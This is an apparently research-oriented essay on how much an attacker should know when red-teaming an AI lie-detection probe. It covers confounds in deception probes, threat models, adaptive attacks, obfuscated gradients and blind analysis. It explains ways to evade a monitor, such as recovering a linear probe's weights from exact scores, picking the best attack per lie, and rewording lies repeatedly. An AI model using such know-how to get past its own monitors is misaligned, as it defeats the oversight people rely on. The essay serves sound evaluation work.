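# How Much an Attacker Should Know When Testing an AI Monitor

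## The detector, the attacker and the two kinds of information

An AI monitor, or detector, reads an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags misbehaviour, such as a lie to a user or an attempt to get round a safety test. Its builder, the person or team that makes it, normally publishes figures to show that it works. Such figures have often proved unreliable in the neighbouring field of image recognition. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defences against deliberately misleading images were soon shown by other researchers to have been tested wrongly or incompletely. One remedy is to bring in an attacker, or red team, to try to show that the builder's claim is false. The attacker can be a person, a team or another AI system, and is separate from the builder.

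Someone then has to decide what the attacker should know. The builder can hand over the detector's code and training data, or only let the attacker send inputs to the detector and see what it flags. The builder can also share a second kind of information, such as which weaknesses it has ruled out and what result it is counting on. These choices affect what the attacker finds, and how informative it is if the attacker finds nothing.

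### A probe that catches 95% of lies

The running example is a hypothetical lie detector. It is a probe, a simple classifier that works on the numbers inside a language model while the model writes an answer. The model passes a long vector of numbers, $h$, from layer to layer. The probe multiplies this vector by a fixed set of weights and adds a constant to get a score, $s = w \cdot h + b$. It flags the answer as a lie if the score exceeds a threshold $t$. The builder finds the weights by fitting them to answers already labeled "honest" or "lie". A lie here is a false statement that the model believes to be false, the definition used in *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026).

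The builder says the probe catches 95% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. The 95% is the detection rate, the share of lying answers that score above $t$. The false-positive rate is the share of honest answers that score above $t$. Lowering the threshold $t$ raises both rates, so neither means much without the other. How far to trust a single flag also depends on how common lies are. If a model gives 100,000 answers and 100 of them are lies, the probe flags 95 of the lies and 999 of the honest answers, so about nine flags in ten are false alarms.

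The example is close to a real one. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. Builders of such probes usually set the threshold so that only 1% of control samples (ordinary harmless answers) score above it. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens (word fragments) pooled across all the control samples, whereas the written method called for one average score per sample. When they set the threshold as described, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. Since only the threshold had changed, the old one must have been too low, flagging more than 1% of the control samples. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a third figure, 86.7%, also at a nominal 1% false-positive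 rate, for a separate reproduction with 1,000 control samples.

### How a confound can produce the figure

Even with a correct threshold, a probe may respond to a confound instead of the misbehaviour. A confound is a feature, such as topic or length, that accompanies misbehaviour in the test data. Lie detection is prone to confounds because researchers mostly have to manufacture the lies. They write one system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that tells the model to be honest and another that tells it to lie. Suppose a probe detects only the instruction to lie. Nearly every lie in the test follows such an instruction and almost no control sample does, so the probe can catch 95% of the lies while flagging 1% of the control samples, without any sensitivity to lying itself.

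Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found what looks like a case of this. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may have contained no deception, because the model had answered correctly despite being instructed to lie. The probes did not distinguish these answers from actual lies. Kumar measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random deceptive example above a random honest one (1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing). On the largest model, the AUROC was 1.000 where the model had lied and 0.998 where it had answered correctly. The probe might be detecting an intention to deceive, which would be useful, but Kumar thinks the nearly identical scores favour a simpler explanation, that it recognises the kind of prompt.

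Writing style mattered too. When the largest model answered in eight unusual styles, including pirate talk and academic prose, the average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. Adding four of the styles to the training data brought the average on the other four to 0.983. The drop may be less significant than it seems, because a probe trained on the original, plain data but at a different layer of the same model still averaged about 0.92 across the styles.

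von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, set out to break the link between prompt and label. They had three models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and in character, for instance as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In that data the system prompt alone predicts which answers are false, and most earlier probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on the Llama 3.3 70B model. The researchers then placed the true and the false answer after the same character prompt. One probe dropped from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, which is worse than guessing, while two others barely moved.

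They also built tests in which truth conflicts with a suspected confound. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets; the true answer breaks the formatting rule and the false answer follows it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they tended to rank the correctly formatted false answer as more truthful. The exception had scored 0.196 on the original role-play data, so it is not a counterexample.

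Confounds also cause false alarms that a 1% false alarm rate on control samples does not reveal. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned AI, reports that the probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues often fired on harmless sarcasm and on deceptive lines that the model was only acting out or translating. Both are rare in control samples drawn from ordinary requests.

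The labels may be wrong. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) points out that a model playing a deceitful character may just be following instructions. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may do so by reflex, without aiming to make Alice believe anything. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere. A high detection rate on such examples may not show that the detector can detect lies.

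### Two claims to attack

The builder's sentence therefore contains two claims. The validity claim is that the probe responds to lying rather than to a confound. The robustness claim is that the probe still catches lies when someone tries to evade it.

An attacker testing validity looks for honest answers that the probe flags because they carry the confound, or for lies that pass because they lack it. These errors can occur even when nobody is trying to evade the probe. An attacker testing robustness looks for any lie that passes, including kinds that would never turn up by accident. Ordinary sampling is a poor way to find such lies. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

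The two claims can fail separately. A probe might track lying accurately in normal use and still break when someone deliberately distorts the internal states it reads. A probe that tracks a confound instead of lying might also resist attack, but only until an attacker learns of the confound and uses it to evade the probe. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors under adversarial pressure, so their results are evidence about validity but not robustness.

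How much a lie detector's validity matters depends on its use. Cooney and colleagues separate a "weak hope", in which the detector is one auditing tool among several and can be useful even if it picks up something that only correlates with lying, from a "strong hope", in which it supports confident statements about what a model believes. A confound that tracks general misbehaviour is tolerable under the weak hope but would ruin a safety argument that rests on the strong hope.

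The builder also can't establish that a probe is valid just by testing for suspected confounds. von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on data that separates truth from obedience and from the likelihood of the answer, and it scored 1.000 on all three of their confound tests. They still expect other confounds to exist, and they have direct evidence. On Gemma 4, the probe of Cooney and colleagues was near-perfect on the same three tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character prompt, so the tests did not cover whatever caused the low score.

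### What the builder could tell the attacker

Mechanism knowledge is what the attacker knows about how the detector works. Expectations are what the builder hopes or predicts the test will show, including results so far and assurances that the detector doesn't have some weakness. The table lists the main items of each kind for the hypothetical probe.

| Information | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|
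| Architecture | A linear classifier on one middle layer of the model | Mechanism knowledge |
| Training data | The labelled answers and the prompts behind them | Mechanism knowledge |
| Parameters | The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ | Mechanism knowledge |
| Threshold | The value of $t$ | Mechanism knowledge |
| Query feedback | The score, or only the flag, for each answer the attacker submits | Mechanism knowledge |
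| Known failures | "It flags sarcasm, but we think that is the only problem" | Both |
| Results so far | "It caught 95% of lies at 1% false positives" | Expectation |
| Predicted outcome | "You won't get it below 90%" | Expectation |
| Reasons for confidence | "We balanced the topics, so topic can't be a confound" | Both |

The mixed rows are the awkward ones. An attacker can use the fact that the builder balanced the topics in the training data. But the inference that topic therefore cannot be a confound may still be false, and an attacker who accepts it will look elsewhere. A list of known failures is also mixed. It describes real behaviour of the probe, but it also gives the attacker hints about where the builder has looked and what the builder believes is left to find.

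Results so far count as expectations here, though they could also be classed as facts, because they describe how well the probe did rather than how it works, and they suggest to the attacker how much there is to find. The attacker does need to know what counts as a failure. To identify a missed lie, the attacker needs the threshold and a definition of lying, but not the 95% figure. With the threshold and a set of control samples, an attacker can also measure the false-positive rate instead of taking it on trust, and the history of the 96% figure is a good reason to do so.

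### Three levels of knowledge

Security researchers already grade attackers by how much they know about a detector's mechanism. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) used three grades to test detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them.

- A *zero-knowledge* attacker attacks the underlying model and is unaware that a detector exists. For the probe, this is someone who gets the model to lie and takes no precautions.
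- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows what type of detector is in place and how the builder trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker can train a substitute probe on similar data and practise on that.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker also knows the detector's parameters, here $w$, $b$ and $t$, and can work against the model and the probe together.

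A detector that misses attacks from someone unaware of it will also miss the same attacks from someone who knows more. Likewise, if a detector withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge, it should also withstand one with limited knowledge. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider the limited-knowledge test interesting only when the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded.

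This reasoning assumes that attackers make good use of what they know. Carlini and Wagner warn that the obvious way to set up a perfect-knowledge attack often makes a defence look much stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues later called the zero-knowledge test an "absolute bare-minimum" and discouraged anyone from citing the earlier work to support it.

The three grades don't cover what the attacker knows about other people's expectations. A perfect-knowledge attacker may have every weight of the probe without knowing what the builder expects to happen, while a zero-knowledge attacker may have read a press release that confidently describes the model as honest.

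### Adaptive does not mean white-box

The terms white-box and black-box describe an attacker's access, and are easily confused with static and adaptive, which describe what the attacker does. A white-box attacker sees the detector's parameters and internal states, while a black-box attacker sees only its responses to queries. A static attack uses a fixed set of inputs prepared without regard to the detector under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the inputs to target a particular defence after the builder has finalised it.

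An attacker can adapt with very little access. Carlini and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers that use only the label the classifier outputs. One of them often needs about as small a change to the image as the best white-box attacks, though it takes many more queries. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in its definition of an adaptive attacker for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read. This attacker is black-box, but watches what the agent does and revises the planted text. It also knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, so an attacker can know a design without having access to its internal states.

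An attacker can also have the opposite combination, holding all the weights but running a standard attack on its default settings. Carlini and colleagues consider this an insufficient test even when the standard attack is the best available. In the hypothetical example, an attacker who learns only whether the probe flagged each answer can use that to adjust the next attempt. Query feedback therefore counts as mechanism knowledge, and anyone reporting an "adaptive" test should also say what the attacker could see and how many queries it had.

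### Two rules and three positions

One rule for testing a detector is to hide the builder's expectations from the attacker, so that they don't bias the search for failures. Another is to reveal everything about how the detector works, so that the attack is as strong as possible. The rules seem to conflict because both kinds of information usually come from the same sources. The report that describes the detector's architecture also gives its results and the reasons for trusting them, and the person best able to explain the training data is also the most convinced that it has no confounds. Sharing everything with the attacker therefore reveals the builder's expectations, while keeping the attacker away from the builder may hide how the detector works.

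There are three positions on what the attacker should know. Carlini and colleagues would have the attacker know everything about how the defence works, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a defender should not count on keeping the design secret. Others put hiding expectations first. They can point to blind analysis, in which scientists work on altered data and don't see their real results until the analysis is mostly complete. Stanford News (2015) reported that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter wanted more fields to adopt it. A third group would limit the attacker to what a real adversary would know. In line with this, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, argues that real attackers have no white-box access to a deployed model.

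## The case for telling the attacker everything about the detector

The case for full disclosure begins with a rule about ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military system for sending secret messages. One was that the system's working parts, such as its tables, codebooks and machines, must not need to be secret, so that they could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key had to be secret, and another requirement was that users could change it whenever they liked.

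His reason was that an army has to give its cipher system to many officers, and the enemy could capture it from any of them in battle. He wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries could copy if they wished.

Kerckhoffs also thought that people trusted ciphers too much because so few had seriously studied how to break them. During a war between Russia and Turkey, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to decode the dispatch without it. The officer succeeded within a few hours.

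Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the idea to computers in a 1975 paper, excerpted in *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) for a computer security course. They argued that if a system's safety depends on keys rather than a hidden design, many reviewers can examine the design without weakening the system. Likewise, if an AI monitor works only while nobody understands it, every competent review makes it less safe.

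Saltzer and Schroeder noted that some people, especially those used to military secrecy, disagreed with open design because a secret design makes an attack more expensive and more likely to be noticed. That is a reason not to publish a probe's design, but the builder can still give it to a tester. Kerckhoffs's principle only requires that the system would stay secure if its design were disclosed.

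Carlini and colleagues argue that the principle applies to machine learning even when the attacker can only send queries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of twelve defences for language models, says the same about attacks on chatbots and AI agents.

### What "everything" includes

An attacker who knows everything about the detector can still be limited in what it can do. A threat model, the statement of what a defence is supposed to withstand, covers the attacker's goals and capabilities as well as its knowledge. The builder of the lie detector might claim robustness against people who can write any prompt but cannot alter the numbers inside the model. Someone who overwrites the vector $h$ could defeat any probe, but that wouldn't refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside the stated threat model can be useful research but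 does not break the defence. They also warn that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list what a defender might reveal: the model's architecture and weights, the training algorithm and data, any randomness used when the system runs, and query access. They think a convincing threat model should grant at least the architecture, the training algorithm and queries. Everything on the list concerns how the defense works. The list leaves out the builder's hopes and reasons for confidence, so the argument for full disclosure does not itself require sharing them.

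However, the same researchers want builders to publish specific claims, and their example of a complete claim includes the defence's accuracy. An attacker who reads such a claim learns what result the builder expects.

Giving the attacker working code also saves time. Carlini and colleagues report that the team behind the 2018 study spent five times longer rebuilding the defences than testing them. They also recommend releasing the trained model, since a rebuilt version may differ from the one that produced the published results. The lie detector discussed earlier shows why it helps to have both the code and the model, because its code and written method disagreed about the threshold.

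### Which secrets the builder may keep

Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a small amount of information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about it. An encryption key is the standard example. Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the part of Kerckhoffs's list about replacing the key.

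A system may also make a new random choice for every input, as long as the attacker knows the probabilities. Adding the same random vector to every output is not acceptable, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

The hypothetical probe's parameters are poor secrets by this standard. Retraining the probe is easy, but a new probe fitted to the same answers would probably have similar weights, so an attack on the old one might still work. Carlini and colleagues note that images made to fool one classifier often fool another, even one with a different architecture and training set. An attacker who knows $h$ and sees exact scores could recover the weights, because each score $s = w \cdot h + b$ is a linear equation in the unknown $w$ and $b$, and enough equations determine both. The threshold $t$ is also a poor secret, because a promised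 1% false-positive rate leaves the builder little freedom to choose it.

A builder who wants a legitimate secret could train many probes, tell the attacker about all of them, and pick one at random for each answer. Only a test could show whether this would make the monitor harder to evade.

### Why a weak attack says little

The argument for disclosure depends on what a claim of robustness means. Let $A$ be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. For a lie $x$ and an attack $a$, let $e(a,x)$ equal 1 if the attack gets the lie past the probe and 0 if it does not. The true worst-case attack success rate is

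$$R^* = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \max_{a \in A}\; e(a,x).$$

The maximum is used because a claim of robustness has to hold against the strongest attacker in scope. The claim is false if even one permitted attack gets a lie past the detector, however many others fail.

An adaptive attacker also chooses its methods after the builder has fixed $w$, $b$ and $t$, so the builder cannot count on the probe handling those methods well.

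No tester can try everything in $A$. A tester tries some smaller set $T$ and measures

$$R_T = \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\; \max_{a \in T}\; e(a,x) \;\le\; R^*.$$

When attackers know little about a detector, the measured evasion rate can be far below the true one. Suppose a red team that knows nothing about the probe gets 2% of lies past it, and a second team with the weights and training data gets 60% past the same probe. The 2% mostly reflects the first team's ignorance, but a builder who had hired only that team wouldn't have known this. Disclosure rules out ignorance as an explanation for a low rate, though the attackers could still have been careless or short of time.

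Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) say in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box testing became the norm in research on image classifiers because it allows the strongest attacks, which give the most accurate measure of a defence.

The zero-knowledge test can therefore only show that a detector is weak, since passing it is no evidence that the detector would resist an attacker who knows about it. Carlini and Wagner used the test in 2017 only to show that some detectors failed even against such a weak attacker, and in the 2019 guidelines they say they regret not making this purpose explicit.

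The same reasoning applies to computing power. Athalye and colleagues say that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for defences that, like good encryption, would take more computation to break than current technology can provide. The exception would not cover a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

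Like the robustness claim, the validity claim can be refuted by a single example, in this case a confound that explains the probe's results. An attacker looking for a confound would want the labelled training answers most, because any pattern that separates the lies from the honest answers there is a likely candidate. The worst-case formula doesn't apply directly, because a confound matters in ordinary use only if it occurs there reasonably often.

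### Scoring by the best attack on each lie

A red team usually tries several attacks, and how it combines the results can change the conclusion. Suppose the team starts with 100 lies that the probe normally catches and tries three attacks on each.

| Attack | Lies that get past the probe | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | Numbers 1 to 30 | 30% |
| Second | Numbers 31 to 60 | 30% |
| Third | Numbers 61 to 90 | 30% |
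| Best attack on each lie | Numbers 1 to 90 | 90% |

Suppose a red team tries three attacks on 100 lies, and each attack gets a different 30 past the probe. A builder who reports only the most successful attack would say the probe catches 70% of the lies. But an attacker who can choose a method for each lie gets 90 through, so the probe catches 10%. If all three attacks had worked on the same 30 lies, the probe would catch 70% by either measure. Each attack's success rate is 30% in both cases, so the red team has to record the result of every attack on each lie.

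Athalye et al. and Carlini et al. both recommend scoring a defence by the best attack on each input. Carlini et al. add that, in practice, the strongest single attack often scores close to the combined figure, so a gap as large as the one in the table would be unusual. The combined figure also prevents unhelpful comparisons in which one defence does better against one attack and its rival does better against another.

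This scoring assumes that the attacker can find out which method works on which lie before using it. That is reasonable if the attacker has a copy of the probe to test against privately, but less so if every attempt goes through the live monitor, which would flag the failed ones.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose the probe misses any given rewording of a lie 5% of the time, independently of the others. After 20 rewordings, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%, even if the attacker has no skill. In the worst-case view this is a real weakness, but readers need to know the number of tries to interpret the 64%.

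### The hidden gradients of 2018

The best-known evidence for this position is the 2018 study of image classifiers by Athalye and colleagues, which focuses on the gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in each pixel would raise the classifier's error. An attacker who has it knows which way to adjust all the pixels at once, and can repeat the adjustment in small steps until the classifier gives the wrong label. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the gradient and has to try changes and watch the output. Carlini and colleagues say that attacks with the gradient generally need under 1,000 steps on standard image tests, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.

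By 2018 builders routinely tested their defences against attacks of this kind, and many defences seemed to withstand them. Athalye and colleagues found that many of these defences had made the gradient useless without removing the weakness, an effect they called obfuscated gradients. The misleading images still existed, but the usual attacks had no reliable direction in which to look for them. Some defences included an operation like rounding, whose output stays flat and then jumps, so the gradient was zero or undefined. Others randomly changed the image or the network, so a gradient calculated for one random choice was misleading for the next. A few ran such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or became enormous. Some builders had obscured the gradient by accident.

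The researchers examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. The builders claimed that all nine resisted white-box attacks, but none provided a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. For each of these, the researchers worked out what was hiding the gradient and designed an attack that got round it while staying within the builder's stated threat model. They broke six completely and one partially.

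For several of the defences, the study gives the classifier's accuracy (the share of images it labels correctly) under both the builders' own attack and the new one. The rows use different datasets and limits, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy, builders' attack | Accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel into a row of ones and zeros | Jumps in the encoding | 50% | 0% |
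| Thermometer encoding plus training on attack images | Jumps in the encoding | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from patches, and similar transformations | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the image first | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

The attackers broke the random defences without knowing the random choices, which the rules allow a defender to keep secret. They knew the probabilities, and accuracy still fell to zero. The paper proposing the resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", and the PixelDefend paper had dismissed an attack on the whole system as too difficult and resource-intensive. An attacker who accepted either judgement would not have broken that defence.

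The two defences that did not hide their gradients both trained the classifier on attack images. The researchers could not reduce either defence's accuracy below what its builders had claimed. Even the stronger defence's claim was modest, since it labelled only 47% of images correctly under attack.

However, the study does not compare informed attackers with uninformed ones. The builders had full access to their own defences and had usually tried white-box attacks themselves. The second team differed in trying to understand why those attacks had failed. The results are good evidence that attacks adapted to a defence beat generic ones, and that a builder's failure to break their own defence is little evidence that it works. They are weaker evidence about how much access alone contributed.

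### When a black-box attack does better

One of the seven defences, the thermometer defence, had shown a warning sign before anyone broke it. When its builders tested it with the extra training, accuracy was 80% under a white-box attack but only 67% under a black-box attack that used misleading images made for a different model.

A white-box attacker has everything the black-box attacker has and could use the same images, so the best white-box attack must reduce accuracy to 67% or lower. The white-box attack that left it at 80% was therefore not the best one. The new attack brought accuracy down to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieved without thermometer encoding.

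Another of the nine papers proposed detecting misleading images with a measure called local intrinsic dimensionality, which compares an image's distances to its nearest neighbours. The measure was not intended as a defence, but the paper reported a 0% success rate for an attack that tried to fool the classifier and the detector at once. Athalye and colleagues then used images from an attack that ignored the detector. The detector labelled 97% of them harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary images. So the attack designed to fool the detector had failed because gradient descent got stuck, not because the detector was hard to fool.

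Testers should check the attack as well as the defence. Carlini and colleagues suggest several ways to do this. Giving the attacker more room to change the image should never lower its success rate, and with unlimited room the rate should reach 100%, since the attacker could swap in a different picture. Random guessing should not find failures that a careful search misses. They also recommend trying any new attack on a system that is known to be insecure or was deliberately made so. If the attack fails there, its failure on the real defence is not evidence that the defence works.

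### Refutation without proof

An obvious objection is that telling a red team everything about the detector still doesn't establish how it performs in the worst case. The builder's claim covers every attacker in scope, and a fully informed red team is only one of them. Another team might later find a better attack. Carlini and colleagues say that testers should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends as long as necessary, but no real red team can be that thorough.

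Supporters of disclosure accept this. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because it requires that no attack works. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one attack that works, while the defender has to rule out all of them. A test can therefore refute a claim of robustness but never prove it. In the notation above, $R_T$ is a lower bound on $R^*$. If $R_T$ is 60%, the claim that the probe resists attack is false, regardless of how other attacks perform. If $R_T$ is 2%, the true rate could be anything from 2% upwards. Full disclosure makes a low figure more credible because the test is more likely to find a strong attack if one exists, but the figure is still only a lower bound.

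A proof would supply the missing upper bound. For the linear probe, part of one is easy. If a lie scores $s$, above the threshold $t$, then no change to the vector $h$ of length less than

$$\frac{s - t}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

can bring the score down to the threshold, where $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. This holds against every attacker, however well informed. But it covers only that lie, and it doesn't say how far a change of prompt can move $h$, which is what the builder needs to know. Carlini and colleagues describe the same limitation in proofs for image classifiers, which typically cover small changes to a particular set of images and offer no guarantee for others. Schwinn and colleagues add that most such methods have not scaled to large datasets or have been very expensive to run, and that the size of language models makes both problems worse. For now, a builder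 who wants evidence about a probe on a large model has to rely mainly on attacks.

Those attacks are also harder to check than they were for images. Schwinn and colleagues report that even unconstrained attacks on language models do not reliably succeed without considerable manual effort, so the tester can't treat a success rate below 100% as a sign of a faulty attack. Nasr and colleagues say that automated attacks on language models are slow, expensive and routinely do worse than skilled people. A red team can have all of the probe's weights and still lack a good way to use them. The team can still try the same attack on a deliberately weakened probe, which would at least show whether the team can find a known flaw.

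## The case for hiding what the builder expects

A red team that has every weight of the probe still has to decide where to look, when to stop and what to count as a successful attack. Advocates of hiding the builder's expectations worry that even honest people who know the hoped-for answer tend to make these decisions in ways that lead to it. Frank Dunnington, a physicist who measured a property of the electron in the early 1930s, warned that "it is easier than is generally realized to unconsciously work toward a certain value". He wrote that he could not change nature, but he could look for corrections that moved his result in the direction he wanted. Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, present him as an example for physicists to follow, although they date the modern practice of blind analysis in their field to around 1990.

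### Where to look, when to stop and what to count

Researchers' expectations can lead them to search in the wrong place. Klein and Roodman retell a story from the physicist Burton Richter, whose team was looking for a rare decay of the pion, a short-lived particle. An earlier experiment had put the rate at no more than about one in a million, so the team concentrated on reducing background noise. Then they heard that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had seen the decay at a rate of about one in ten thousand. Richter switched from delayed signals to prompt ones and found the decay immediately. He said the team could have seen it on the first day.

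A builder who says that balanced topics rule out a topic confound could misdirect a red team in the same way. The news from CERN also gave Richter an expectation, which was correct and led him straight to the signal. But a builder hires a red team because nobody knows yet whether the builder's assurances are correct.

Expectations also affect when people stop checking. In 1915 Albert Einstein and W. J. de Haas measured the ratio of magnetism to angular momentum in iron. The theory they were testing predicted 1 in its units, and they got 1.02 ± 0.10. As later experimenters removed sources of error, their results converged on the correct value, 2, which is nearly ten error bars from the 1915 figure. Oser (2010), in *Blind Analyses*, says Einstein and de Haas knew about problems such as stray magnetic fields, but thought they had them under control once the result agreed with the theory.

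Suppose the builder of the lie detector predicts that no attack will push its detection rate below 90%. The red team's first attack contains a bug and leaves the rate at 93%. This matches the prediction, so the team writes it up. If a working attack had cut the rate to 40%, the team might have spent a week looking for mistakes in its own code. When people check surprising results more carefully than expected ones, the mistakes they miss are mostly those that support the expectation.

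Finally, expectations can influence which data people count. Oser describes physicists in the 1960s who reported that a peak in their data, produced by a particle called the A2 meson, was really two peaks. They had been discarding whole runs in which the split did not appear, and the detector was so complicated that they could always find some fault to justify it.

Much smaller choices can matter too. Oser imagines a student who applies ten selection rules to 2,500 events in search of a new particle. For each rule, any cutoff between 0.88 and 0.92 is defensible, and the student picks whichever makes the signal strongest. Oser reports a simulation of this procedure on 1,000 datasets that contained no particle. The chance of a "three-sigma" signal, which physicists would take as a hint of something real, rose from 0.2% to 4.5%.

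A red team has similar discretion. Suppose that in 100 attempts, 10 clear lies get past the probe, along with 15 false answers that the model may have believed. The attack success rate is 10% if the team leaves out the doubtful answers and 25% if it counts them. A team that has heard the builder predict 10% has a reason to leave out the doubtful answers.

Overcounting is easier to correct than leaving an attack untried, because anyone can rerun a reported success and check the answer. The builder's expectations are therefore most harmful when the red team reports a low success rate, since they may have widened the gap between the measured rate $R_T$ and the worst case $R^*$.

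### How blind analysis works

Physicists' main remedy is to hide the result from the people doing the analysis. *Blind Analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) describes how one investigator, or more usually a computer program, alters the data values or the labels. The rest of the team then chooses its methods and fixes its bugs without seeing the real result. Before anyone reveals the result, the team should agree that it is confident enough to publish whatever comes out. The team can run more analyses afterwards, but should label them "post-blind".

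One way to alter the values is a hidden offset. KTeV, an experiment on particles called kaons, was measuring a small quantity on which two earlier experiments disagreed. Instead of the fitted value $x$, the computer displayed

$$x_{\text{shown}} = \pm x + C,$$

where the program chose both the constant $C$ and the sign at random and kept them secret. Suppose a correction changes the displayed value by 3 units. The constant is the same before and after, so the physicists learn that the correction matters and by how much. They cannot tell whether it has brought them closer to the answer they were hoping for.

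Shuffling labels does the same for comparisons between groups. An analyst of a drug trial might not know which patients received the placebo, but could still spot an impossible blood pressure. MacCoun and Perlmutter say that a good method must leave enough of the data's structure visible for researchers to find errors and spurious correlations.

Oser gives an example in which blinding seems to have changed the answer. In the early 1980s, a group led by Fairbank reported charges one third the size of the electron's on small levitated spheres. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the group repeat the work with random numbers, unknown to them, added to the charges. When the group subtracted those numbers at the end, the one-third charges had disappeared. The second analysis used new data, so blinding may not be the whole explanation, but Oser says there is still no credible evidence for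 such free charges.

Physicists disagree about what to do if a mistake turns up after a result is revealed. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), a team must accept the result without changing any step for the procedure to be fully blind. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and suggest that the team describe what it changed after unblinding.

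### Dunnington's missing angle

Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, $e/m$, for which earlier experiments had given widely differing values. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, explains that the ratio was proportional to the angle $\theta$ between the source of the electrons and the detector. In simplified form,

$$\frac{e}{m} = K\theta,$$

where $K$ stands for everything else that went into the calculation.

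The design called for an angle of about 340°. Dunnington asked his machinist to build the part close to that angle and not to tell him the exact value. He then took his data and worked out the corrections, which he could do because none of them depended on the exact angle. He measured the angle only after the analysis was complete, then substituted it for the nominal 340° and published the result.

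A one-degree difference in the angle would change the result by about 0.3%. If the angle could have been off by a degree or more in either direction, Dunnington could not tell whether a 0.1% correction moved his result towards the value he favoured. He could still judge whether the correction was right, because he knew how the apparatus worked and had hidden only the exact angle from himself.

The method is still in use. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes an experiment on muonium, an atom made of a positive muon and an electron. A program adds a secret offset to the microwave frequency that the physicists apply, and hides the signal generator's display. The person who wrote the program and the person who holds the password are not allowed to do the analysis. The team revealed the offset in May 2023. It was −1,926 Hz.

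The hypothetical probe has no equivalent of Dunnington's missing angle, because an attacker who has $w$, $b$, $t$ and a set of labelled answers can calculate the detection rate in seconds. Hiding the builder's 95% therefore does not keep the attacker from finding a similar number. The builder can still withhold its predictions, its assurances and the figures it has already reported. This is a weaker form of blinding than Dunnington's because the attacker can form expectations from its own measurements, although at least these don't come from someone with a stake in the result.

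### Clever Hans and the people in the room

In the early twentieth century a German horse called Clever Hans seemed able to add. Someone would write two numbers on a blackboard, and Hans would tap out the sum with his hoof. Critics suspected that his trainer was signalling to him but could not find any signals. When they sent the trainer out of the room, Hans still got most of the answers right.

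Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both of the numbers Hans had to add, and Hans could not give the correct answer. In earlier trials he had been watching the people around him, who unconsciously showed when he had reached the right number of taps.

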